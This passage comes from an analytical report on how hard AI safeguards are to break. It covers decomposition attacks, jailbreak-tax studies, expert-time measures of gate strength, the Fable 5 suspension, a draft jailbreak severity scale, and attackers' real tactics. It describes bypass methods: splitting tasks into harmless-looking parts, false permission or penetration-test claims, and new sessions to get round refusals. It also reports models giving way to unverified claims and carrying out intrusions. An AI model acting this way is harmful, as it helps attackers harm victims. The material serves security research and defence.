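Crescendo scored 13.0% on GPT-5, which is lower than the score from random guessing, so its uplift was negative.

Decomposition did much better against GPT-5 because the model answered 48.3% of the sub-questions but hardly any of the whole questions. It left the rest of the sub-questions unanswered, and many of those can't have looked harmless to it. Some of these attempts would therefore not meet Sun and colleagues' conditions for decomposition.

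Gemini 2.5 Pro refused far less often. It answered 64.7% of the questions correctly when asked directly, and ordinary jailbreaks did better than decomposition on it. Splitting a question introduces errors, so it only helps the attacker if the model would otherwise refuse. A strong model that receives the whole question can compare the four options. If it receives only fragments, the small model has to generate the sub-questions and then work out the answer from the replies, and it can make mistakes at either step.

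Brown and colleagues confirmed this loss of accuracy on the original WMDP questions, which models answer freely. Decomposition scored lower on them than asking directly. The result also counts against another explanation of the attack's success, that splitting a question helps because the strong model does more work on it. If that were so, splitting should have helped on WMDP too.

### How far to trust the scores

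Fifty questions is a small sample. Brown and colleagues repeated the attacks up to five times, which reduces the effect of chance on each question but not the effect of choosing these 50. A different set of 50 similar questions could move a score near 50% by as much as 14 points in either direction. Decomposition's lead over jailbreaks on GPT-5 is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but the differences of a few points elsewhere in the table could be due to that choice.

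The answer key is also uncertain. Brown and colleagues treat an answer as correct if three strong models agree on it, so an attack gets credit for extracting a mistake that all three share. The questions are also multiple choice, as in Glukhov and colleagues' experiments, and choosing an option from a list is much easier than carrying out the work.

The choice of weak model matters more than either of these problems. Qwen2.5-7B is small enough to run on a good home computer, but an attacker could rent a server and use a much better open model. Brown and colleagues tried this with a simpler version of the attack, and the table gives three of their results.

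| Attacker's own model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

GPT-5's help did not improve Qwen3-235B's score and raised Qwen2.5-72B's by 10 points. An attacker using Qwen2.5-72B alone would have scored 68%, well above the 50.6% the small model reached with GPT-5's help. The large uplift for Llama 3.1 405B overstates the attacker's gain, because that model refused some of the questions and an attacker could fine-tune it to stop refusing.

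The filters made some of this inevitable, because two of the three models that had to agree on every answer, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, are free to download. The set therefore contains only questions that free models could answer at least once. The benchmark can show that decomposition transfers knowledge from a gated model to a weak one, but not that GPT-5's gates were protecting knowledge that a well-equipped attacker lacked. Showing that would require questions that the best gated models can answer and the best open models can't, and someone would have to replace them whenever a better open model appeared.

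### Agents that have to finish the job

Multiple-choice tests leave open whether a model can complete a harmful task from start to finish. DecompBench, which Kothamasu and colleagues built for agents working inside a simulated company, comes closer to testing this. Its tasks had to meet four conditions:

- The whole task is clearly harmful.
- It takes several steps that depend on one another.
- Each step looks harmless by itself.
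- A weak unrestricted model cannot complete the whole task.

Kothamasu and colleagues judged success mainly by the state the agent left the company's systems in. About three-quarters of the checks used fixed rules, such as whether a particular row now existed in a database. For the rest, GPT-4o judged questions such as whether a document was convincing. In a sample of 150 of these judgments, it agreed with one of the researchers 91% of the time.

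Brown and colleagues' subtraction counts all of the stronger models' success on the divided tasks as uplift, because the small unrestricted Llama completed none of the whole tasks. But the small Llama never received the divided versions, and dividing a task also makes it easier to carry out. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused relatively few whole tasks, yet its success rate doubled when the tasks were divided, so some of the apparent uplift must come from simpler instructions.

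Open models also complicate this measurement. GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, completed 53% of the divided tasks, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for Claude Opus 5. An attacker with the hardware to run GLM-5.3 would have had no reason to attack either closed model for these tasks.

A partly completed task can be of little use to an attacker. GPT-5 mini passed 87% of the individual checks on divided tasks but completed only 68% of the tasks. In 57% of the failures caused by its own mistakes, the first error came in the last third of the steps. In one run, the agent invented records meant to blend in with real ones but reused the real records' ID numbers, so a routine check would have exposed them. In another, the first steps succeeded, but the agent then misread a reply, passed the wrong value to every later step, and reported success throughout.

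### Training an open model on harmless answers

Kaunismaa and colleagues measured a more lasting gain, which the attacker keeps without further access to a gated model. They fine-tuned an open model on the gated model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then tested the open model on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. Anthropic had previously used these tasks to test its classifiers.

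The often-quoted result is that this recovered about 40% of a capability gap. The gap is the difference in score between Llama 3.3 70B with its refusal training removed and a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share recovered is

(score after training − score before training) / (Claude's score − score before training)

If Llama scored 2.0 before training and 2.8 afterwards, and Claude scored 4.0, the training would have recovered 40% of the gap. The measured figure was 38.8%.

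An AI judge scored each answer by comparing it with reference answers, one part of the procedure at a time. Kaunismaa and colleagues designed this method because counting technical terms is a weak measure. Their method lowered the score for about half of planted errors (50.9%), compared with 10.5% for counting terms. Counting terms would have put the recovered share at 61.5%, so the choice of measure alone changes the result by more than 20 points.

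Human experts checked the AI judge's choices but not the 40% figure. Chemists read 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks and chose the answer in each pair that would be more useful to a novice. The judge's choice matched theirs 88% of the time, compared with 75% for counting terms and 72% for always choosing the longer answer. These results support the judge's ranking of answers, but the better of two answers may still fail in a laboratory.

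Training Llama without Claude, on chemistry textbooks or on Llama's own answers, improved it little or made it worse. The gain also depended on the subject of the training data: in a separate set of runs, harmless material close to the target subject recovered 34% of the gap, compared with 17% for biology and 11% for inorganic chemistry. The answers all had a similar style and length, so Llama wasn't just learning to sound like Claude.

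The gain was uneven across tasks. On one task, the trained model named the correct overall method in 11% of its answers, up from none, but on another its rate fell from 23% to zero. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model some facts and made it forget others.

Claude's gates reduced the attacker's gain by about a third. Llama recovered 50.9% of the gap when the researchers trained it on harmful answers, compared with 33.7% when they trained it on harmless ones. Using harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus more than made up for this loss, raising the recovery to 71.1%. That figure still refers to the gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the share of the gap with Claude 4 Opus itself would presumably be smaller.

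In conference slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in biology, which depends more on detailed knowledge. Training on harmless answers may be better at bringing out skills an open model partly has than at teaching it new facts.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave a name to the accuracy that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak. They define the tax as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

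jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The jailbroken model's accuracy is the share of correct responses among the questions it answers, so refusals do not lower it. A model that normally gets 80% right and gets 60% right under a jailbreak has lost a quarter of its accuracy, which is a jailbreak tax of 25%.

Harmful answers are hard to grade, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to involve crime, so that the model's existing training made it refuse, and compared the results with those for problems reworded to involve harmless subjects such as unicorns.

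In one problem, the model had to work out how much more cargo one worker earned than another. It correctly answered 20 kilograms but refused a version about smuggling. When jailbroken, it confidently showed its working for the smuggling version but got 7 kilograms.

The loss of accuracy varied widely across eight jailbreaks. Some barely reduced accuracy, while PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, caused a relative drop of 91% for Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics. The model normally gets 94% of these problems right, but only about 8% of its jailbroken answers were correct. A jailbreak's success rate, meaning how often it got an answer, did not predict how good the answers were, so ranking attacks by success rate could put a nearly useless one at the top.

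The jailbreak tax was no smaller for larger models in that study, which compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Newer evidence suggests that larger models do have a smaller tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of harmless biology and science questions. The average tax was 33.1% for the small Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no jailbreak and the average under the jailbreaks.

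| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Virology | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Gene-cloning problems | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Most of Opus 4.6's loss came from the cloning problems. It lost an average of about 3 points on the other four tests. The cloning problems are long and take several steps of reasoning, and jailbreaks that encode the text made them much longer.

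The two studies probably disagree because they used different attacks. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested disguise a question in a cipher, which a more capable model is better at decoding. In the 2025 study, the attacks that reduced accuracy most had another model rewrite the question. No target model, however capable, can recover a detail that the rewriting changed or dropped. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and reported the best, as a determined attacker would.

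Reasoning seems to decline more than memory. Across all the Claude models, the tax was 21.8% on the graduate-level science questions, where reasoning helps the most, and 12.0% on the WMDP questions, where reasoning helps the least. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because it rests on only five tests.

Jailbreaks reduced performance much more in a preliminary test with agents. A version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training attempted 30 biology research tasks under nine jailbreaks, and its score fell by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% on single questions. The agent often ignored instructions to keep its work disguised, so these runs don't show how much a better-adapted attack would lower the score.

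Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks reducing a model's capability when they argue that the model is safe. One jailbreak that could get past Anthropic's classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Most of the other 27 jailbreaks do not defeat the current classifiers, so an attacker could not choose freely among them. Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they assume that jailbreaks reduce accuracy equally on harmless and harmful questions.

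### Measuring uplift on people

Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can serve as a cheap stand-in for a person without expertise. Studies with real people indicate how imperfect that substitute may be. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices attempted eight sets of biosecurity-related problems on a computer, some with up to 13 hours to work. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also taken four of the tests, and the novices with models beat them on three.

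The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. Zhang takes this to mean that the novices were not drawing on the models' full capability. A test in which a program runs the attack and combines the answers could therefore overstate what an unskilled person would achieve by hand.

Laboratory work demands skills that a computer test cannot measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, they attempted five hands-on tasks without human guidance. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measures how well people perform with help that classifiers might otherwise block. Measuring how much of that help an attack recovers would require a third group that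 tries to get it with the classifiers switched on.

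## How hard are the strongest gates to break, and how serious is a break?

By December 2025, experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) had broken the gates of every AI system they had tested, sometimes in ten minutes and sometimes after more than seven hours. How much a break helps an attacker depends on what it unlocks, which can range from an answer to one borderline question to a whole forbidden subject.

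### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A *minor* jailbreak gets the model to do something that its classifiers block mostly as a safety margin, so the answer is very unlikely to be harmful. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour and little else. A *universal* jailbreak unlocks an entire class of dangerous behaviours.

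If a hobbyist tricks the chatbot that refuses to design robots into explaining how a toy robot steers, the jailbreak is minor, because the developer had no real reason to withhold that. A jailbreak is narrow if it works for questions about motors but fails for questions about batteries, and universal if it works for any question about robots.

Attackers need that breadth for tasks with many steps. Suppose a project has ten gated steps, and a jailbreak has an independent 90% chance of working on each. The attacker gets through all ten about 35% of the time, or about one time in a thousand if the chance per step is 50%. The attacker can retry a failed step, but each retry takes time and gives the provider another chance to notice. The attacker also can't prepare every question in advance, because practical work goes wrong in unexpected ways. If the robot's motor overheats, for example, the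 hobbyist needs to ask something new.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this reasoning to biology. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated troubleshooting, tailored to their situation, over several steps. It is therefore less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence.

In cybersecurity, a single answer can matter more, since one working exploit for a widely used program may do serious damage. OpenAI prioritizes broadly reusable attacks there too, but also tracks failures on single tasks that would supply an important step towards severe harm.

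### Expert time as a measure

AISI measures the strength of a gate by how long its experts, posing as attackers, need to find a universal jailbreak. This is a method that reliably extracts forbidden answers with accuracy close to that of a similar model without gates, so jailbreaks that ruin the quality of the answers don't count.

The best-known comparison, from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covers two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. Experts broke the earlier system in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The later system took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

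Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, gave two further comparisons from AISI's tests.

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful subjects and on biology | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

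Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric" that the team is trying to improve. The ten-minute figure mostly reflects how quickly an expert could apply a known attack, so the ratio of 40 depends partly on which attacks were public at the time. AISI doesn't name the two systems, so they could come from one company that strengthened its gates or from two companies with different gates. The measure also depends on the attackers' skill, and Davies said the AISI team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. A gate that holds for seven hours in a later test may therefore be stronger than one that held for seven hours in 2025. In February 2026, AISI reported that software could generate universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems, which makes human hours a less complete measure of what an attack requires.

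### Why smarter models are not much safer

AISI has found little evidence that more intelligent models are better at resisting manipulation. Using data from a public attack competition that it ran with Gray Swan AI, it compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). According to Davies, more capable models tended to resist slightly better, but the effect was small compared with the fortyfold difference between the two systems.

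The comparison within a single model is stronger evidence. Breaking the same model's safeguards took ten minutes on some subjects and five hours on biology, so general intelligence cannot explain the gap. Davies attributes the gap to the developers' targeted work on biology, such as separate classifiers and extra training.

The subject may also help explain why the biology gates took so long to break. AISI notes that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend without obstructing honest users. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses, so the long times for biology are weak evidence of how well cyber gates would resist attack.

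Making a model more capable can even help an attacker, who can communicate with it undetected by using a language or code that the model can interpret but the classifier monitoring it cannot. Developers therefore have to improve the classifier along with the model.

Models with downloadable weights are much harder to protect, partly because the developer cannot fix copies that people already have. According to a summary of Davies's talk, these models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

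A gate that an expert can break in a day may still be useful. AISI believes that strong defences on the most capable models delay dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and widely available. Defenders can use this delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", to repair weaknesses and prepare for attacks.

### Tests of the newest models

As of late November 2026, AISI's list of red-team publications includes no jailbreak test of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI did test GPT-6.2 Astra on network attacks, but the cyber safeguards were off, so the test does not show how hard they are to break. AISI has also had less access to Anthropic's models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before its release, so AISI could not find problems in time for the company to change the safeguards before launch.

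OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the version before 6.2, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That suggests better refusal training, but a refusal rate cannot be converted into expert hours. An attacker needs only one method that works, so OpenAI's multi-turn tests count a defence as successful only if it holds against every attempt in a given budget.

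OpenAI also ran automated searches for new jailbreaks. One part used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, not counting the attacking models. The searches found more jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. The searchers could see the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, so an outsider would probably need more effort to find the same weaknesses.

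### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to agree on how serious a break is. Anthropic tested the model's gates extensively before releasing it on June 9, 2026. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks but no universal one.

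This averages one attempt every 36 seconds, so many of the attempts were probably automated or small variations on one another. The 1,000 hours combine the work of many people with different skill levels, so they are not comparable with AISI's seven.

Anthropic also ran an automated attack that could take up to 400 turns and backtrack whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attack succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concluded that breaking the cyber gates was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

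An agent may do a lot before a gate reacts. According to the same document, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but only after an average of 27 turns. Early steps in such work can resemble ordinary programming.

#### Early claims of a bypass

Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions and obtained information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It added that nearly all language models can be coaxed past their refusals, a known weakness, but that this does not disable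 the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks.

Others took the claims more seriously, including Schneier (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction "was bypassed within days". Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Someone who gets past refusal training but not the classifiers has still broken one gate. Whether that break is serious depends on what the answers enable a person to do, which a few screenshots cannot establish.

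*A Red Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an outside test by AI4I, offers more systematic evidence. An AI model attacked both systems without a human expert, refining its prompts in response to the answers. In the worst case, it succeeded on 6.1% of the harmful aims with Fable 5 and 11.5% with Opus 4.8. AI4I counted 702 harmful answers from Fable 5, covering every category of harm in the study, and concluded that even the best-tested models remain reliably breakable under sustained automated attack. These results are consistent with the bug bounty, because an attacker can find hundreds of narrow successes without finding one method that works across a whole subject.

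#### The Amazon report and the export controls

Amazon researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. The order required Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, three days after the launch.

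The government's concern is understandable. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so only the gates kept the public from using hacking skills that Anthropic reserved for a small vetted group. If Amazon's researchers could get past those gates within days, hostile researchers might too.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic therefore classified the bypass as minor and described the work involved as routine defence.

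This is a good answer about the examples in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show what else the technique could have unlocked. Given the same prompts and a harder program to examine, Fable 5 might have found flaws that weaker models would miss. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, although it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards used before and after the incident and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

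0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems, accepts that the bypass deserved the attention it got. But its *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* argues that the number of unpublicized jailbreaks that already work is a more interesting measure of a model's resilience. By that measure, neither the government, which acted after one report, nor Anthropic, whose rebuttal addressed that report, was looking at the whole problem. However, 0DIN benefits when jailbreaks look numerous, and a count doesn't measure severity, since eleven minor jailbreaks could be less dangerous than one that is narrow but harmful.

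#### The return and its cost

On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days offline.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though that rate may not hold for variations on the technique. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, but the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company gave no figure for the increase.

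In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz defends accepting some false alarms. At launch, Fable 5's gates sent about 5% of ordinary queries to Opus. Mowshowitz argues that the realistic alternative was no public Fable, which would have left users with Opus for every query. The suspension put them in that position for 19 days. Mowshowitz still wants Anthropic to lower the rate to 1% and then 0.1%.

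### A scale for severity

Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. After the suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale it was developing with other companies. The scale uses four criteria to rate findings from CJS-0 (informational only) to CJS-4 (critical).

| Criterion | What it measures | High score | Low or zero score |
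|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts | Other available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many distinct attack tasks the technique works on | Many targets or types of attack | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
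| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Capability gain measures how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponisation reflects how much prompting skill the attacker needs. For example, a jailbreak might be very easy to use but produce a hundred supposed vulnerabilities, of which only three are real. Its capability gain would be lower because the attacker would need expertise to identify the real ones.

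An assessor adds up the four scores to reach a provisional level. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They may raise it for a single very dangerous result, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They may also raise it if the developer cannot quickly fix the weakness, or if the jailbreak is much more dangerous when combined with other known ones.

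If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and public it is. Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. Essentially the same output today would provide zero gain, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

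By the same rule, the Amazon bypass would be CJS-0 if weaker models could match everything it unlocked. The rating therefore depends on which tools the assessor uses for comparison and whether those tools get the same starting information, since a model has an easier task when told where to look. A jailbreak can also become more severe if a developer puts a stronger model behind the same gates, because it may then unlock rare skills where it used to unlock only commonplace ones.

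OpenAI's testers instead start by measuring how much behaviour a jailbreak unlocks that the company's policies forbid. If it unlocks any, they test how much of its normal ability the jailbroken model retains, using ExploitBench for cybersecurity. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria.

Anthropic's scale includes a comparison with other available tools, but OpenAI's description of this method does not. A jailbreak that gets a model to break policy and produce a common exploit could therefore count as a finding at OpenAI but score CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a shared rating system, which would have to resolve such differences.

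### Scoring a series of harmless requests

The CJS scale is designed for individual jailbreak techniques, so it is awkward to apply to a decomposition attack. The hobbyist who collects answers about torque, current, batteries and sensors could find each one in a textbook, so an assessor who scored each request separately would give each a capability gain of zero. But the hobbyist might still not be able to produce the combined design with other tools.

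The assessor could instead treat the whole series as one technique and measure its capability gain as the uplift on the finished task. Breadth might be high because splitting works for many tasks, and discoverability would be high because researchers have published the general method. Ease of weaponisation would be low for someone who has to split the task and combine the answers by hand, and higher for someone with a program that does this reliably.

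Even so, the scale may not cover this attack. Anthropic defines a jailbreak as an unusual way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, but the hobbyist may ask ordinary questions and receive only permitted answers. The rule about combinations lets assessors raise a jailbreak's level when it links with other open findings. It doesn't clearly apply to harmless answers that become dangerous together, because none of them is a finding by itself.

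OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and tools, and it assesses cyber risk over a whole operation or campaign. But its method for rating jailbreaks starts with how much forbidden behaviour they unlock, and a series of permitted answers would probably count as unlocking none.

Measuring expert time leaves a similar gap. AISI measures how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, but some attackers don't need one. They have to plan the task, check the answers and fit them together, which could take the same effort whether an expert would need ten minutes or seven hours to find a universal jailbreak.

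The usual repair, training a classifier to block the attack, is also less useful. Anthropic could do this for the technique in Amazon's report because the technique was recognisable, but a classifier that blocked the hobbyist's question about motor torque would also block a physics student who asked the same thing.

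## What do attackers do in practice?

Attackers do split forbidden work across sessions, but many get past a model's gates just by claiming to have permission. If the model still refuses, some reword the request and others take it to another model. The evidence comes from police investigations, AI companies' reports on accounts they banned, and records that attackers exposed by mistake.

### Logs from attackers' own machines

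In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published a study of attackers' prompt logs. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save the user's prompts on the computer where they run. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), some attackers accidentally exposed these logs online, where Talos found them.

Talos calls its collection "a significant corpus" but does not say how many attackers it covers or how it chose the cases to publish. Its analysts describe about ten operations, judging each operator's aims and skill from whatever records survived. For one operation, they had two long sessions in which the model took more than 4,200 actions. For another, they had no conversations, only the operator's standing instructions to the model and the resulting programs and data. Some operators may not have been criminals, since Talos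 often could not distinguish security testers working for a client from attackers posing as testers, and one bug hunter appeared to be legitimate. The study therefore shows how some attackers work but cannot be used to estimate how often they succeed.

Talos found no elaborate jailbreaks. Many operators claimed to own the system they were attacking, or described the work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, and they did not have to provide proof. One saved the claim in the model's memory so that every new session started with it. Others split risky work across sessions and files. Axios adds that some opened a new session partway through a task to get around a restriction.

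*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) leads with task splitting, but Talos names ownership claims among the most common methods, though it gives no counts for any of them. Task splitting and ownership claims need different defences, because Anthropic's verification programme can test a claim of permission but has no claim to check in a well-split task.

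The clearest case of task splitting was Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran whole intrusions unattended. Its makers divided the work among more than a dozen specialised AI agents and 15 written playbooks, and worded the instructions neutrally. No agent had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted.

The table summarises five of the operations.

| Operator | How the model responded | What the operator got |
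|---|---|---|
| A novice building a tool to flood websites with traffic | Built the basic tool, then resisted further requests | A working but limited tool |
| An experienced mass emailer with little programming skill | Objected that the emails were deceptive, then gave way | A large mailing platform that kept breaking |
| A Spanish speaker attacking cryptocurrency apps | Refused, so the operator switched to an uncensored model | Several break-ins, including a database of over 1,300 users |
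| A Portuguese-speaking security tester | Demanded written permission in one session, but accepted "it's my own site" in others | About 1.9 million password guesses and no successful login |
| The operators of Hephaestus | Little or no resistance | Several break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia |

Talos concludes that the gates "did not provide much protection". Its cases are more mixed, since the models refused or demanded proof of permission in several of them, but the refusals often came too late or did not last. The novice already had the basic tool when the model began to object. In the emailer's case, the model reversed its position after one unverified claim that the recipients were former customers, then added a justification of its own.

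### How much skill still matters

Talos found that an operator's existing skill largely determined how much they gained from AI. Novices could produce something that worked but could not improve or repair it, while experts built tools that Talos calls "astonishing". A French speaker with moderate skills used AI to turn published research on a software flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords. The operator collected data from 54 of the 9,180 computers on the system's target list. The method was already public, so the model mainly saved the operator programming work.

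Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers scored each account on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of its variation.

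The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Guru and colleagues scored how worrying each case was, including harm that had not yet happened, while Talos looked at what operators ended up with. A novice can get a great deal of dangerous help and still fail to use it. Talos's method may also exaggerate the importance of skill, because its analysts judged skill partly from what each person built, so people who built impressive things would look skilled.

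Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. One example is a lone French-speaking activist who used Claude against European political organisations and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. But the activist also built custom scanning software and exploited a previously undocumented weakness, and Anthropic does not establish how much of that the activist could have done without Claude.

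### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known case of attackers dividing up a task is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

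The attackers built a program around Claude Code that broke each intrusion into technical tasks, such as looking for weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and extracting data. Separate Claude agents carried out the tasks, and the program tracked their progress and combined the results across sessions. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were testing clients' defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude's cooperation.

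Splitting the work probably would not have been enough without the cover story. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent two to six hours in a victim's database, where it logged in with stolen details and ended by sorting the contents by their value as intelligence. An ordinary security test might include the login but has no obvious need for the sorting. The campaign therefore does not meet Sun and colleagues' definition of a decomposition attack, in which a filter should allow every part.

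Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided which data to take. In the database example, they spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated the percentages, and they do not measure how important each task was.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. Its reports included passwords that did not work and public information labelled as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. The group mostly used standard, freely available hacking tools, which suggests that Claude added speed and labour more than new techniques.

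Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any human could type. After detecting it, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. A slower campaign might have lasted longer, but it would have lost much of the speed that made Claude useful.

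#### Doubts and later evidence

Anthropic's report gives outsiders little to check because it names no victims and contains no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. According to AI CERTs, some researchers urge caution because Anthropic's account has had little independent validation. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, closely follows that account and so adds little independent support. The entry describes the group as "likely China nexus", and by September 2026 Anthropic itself was referring to a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign.

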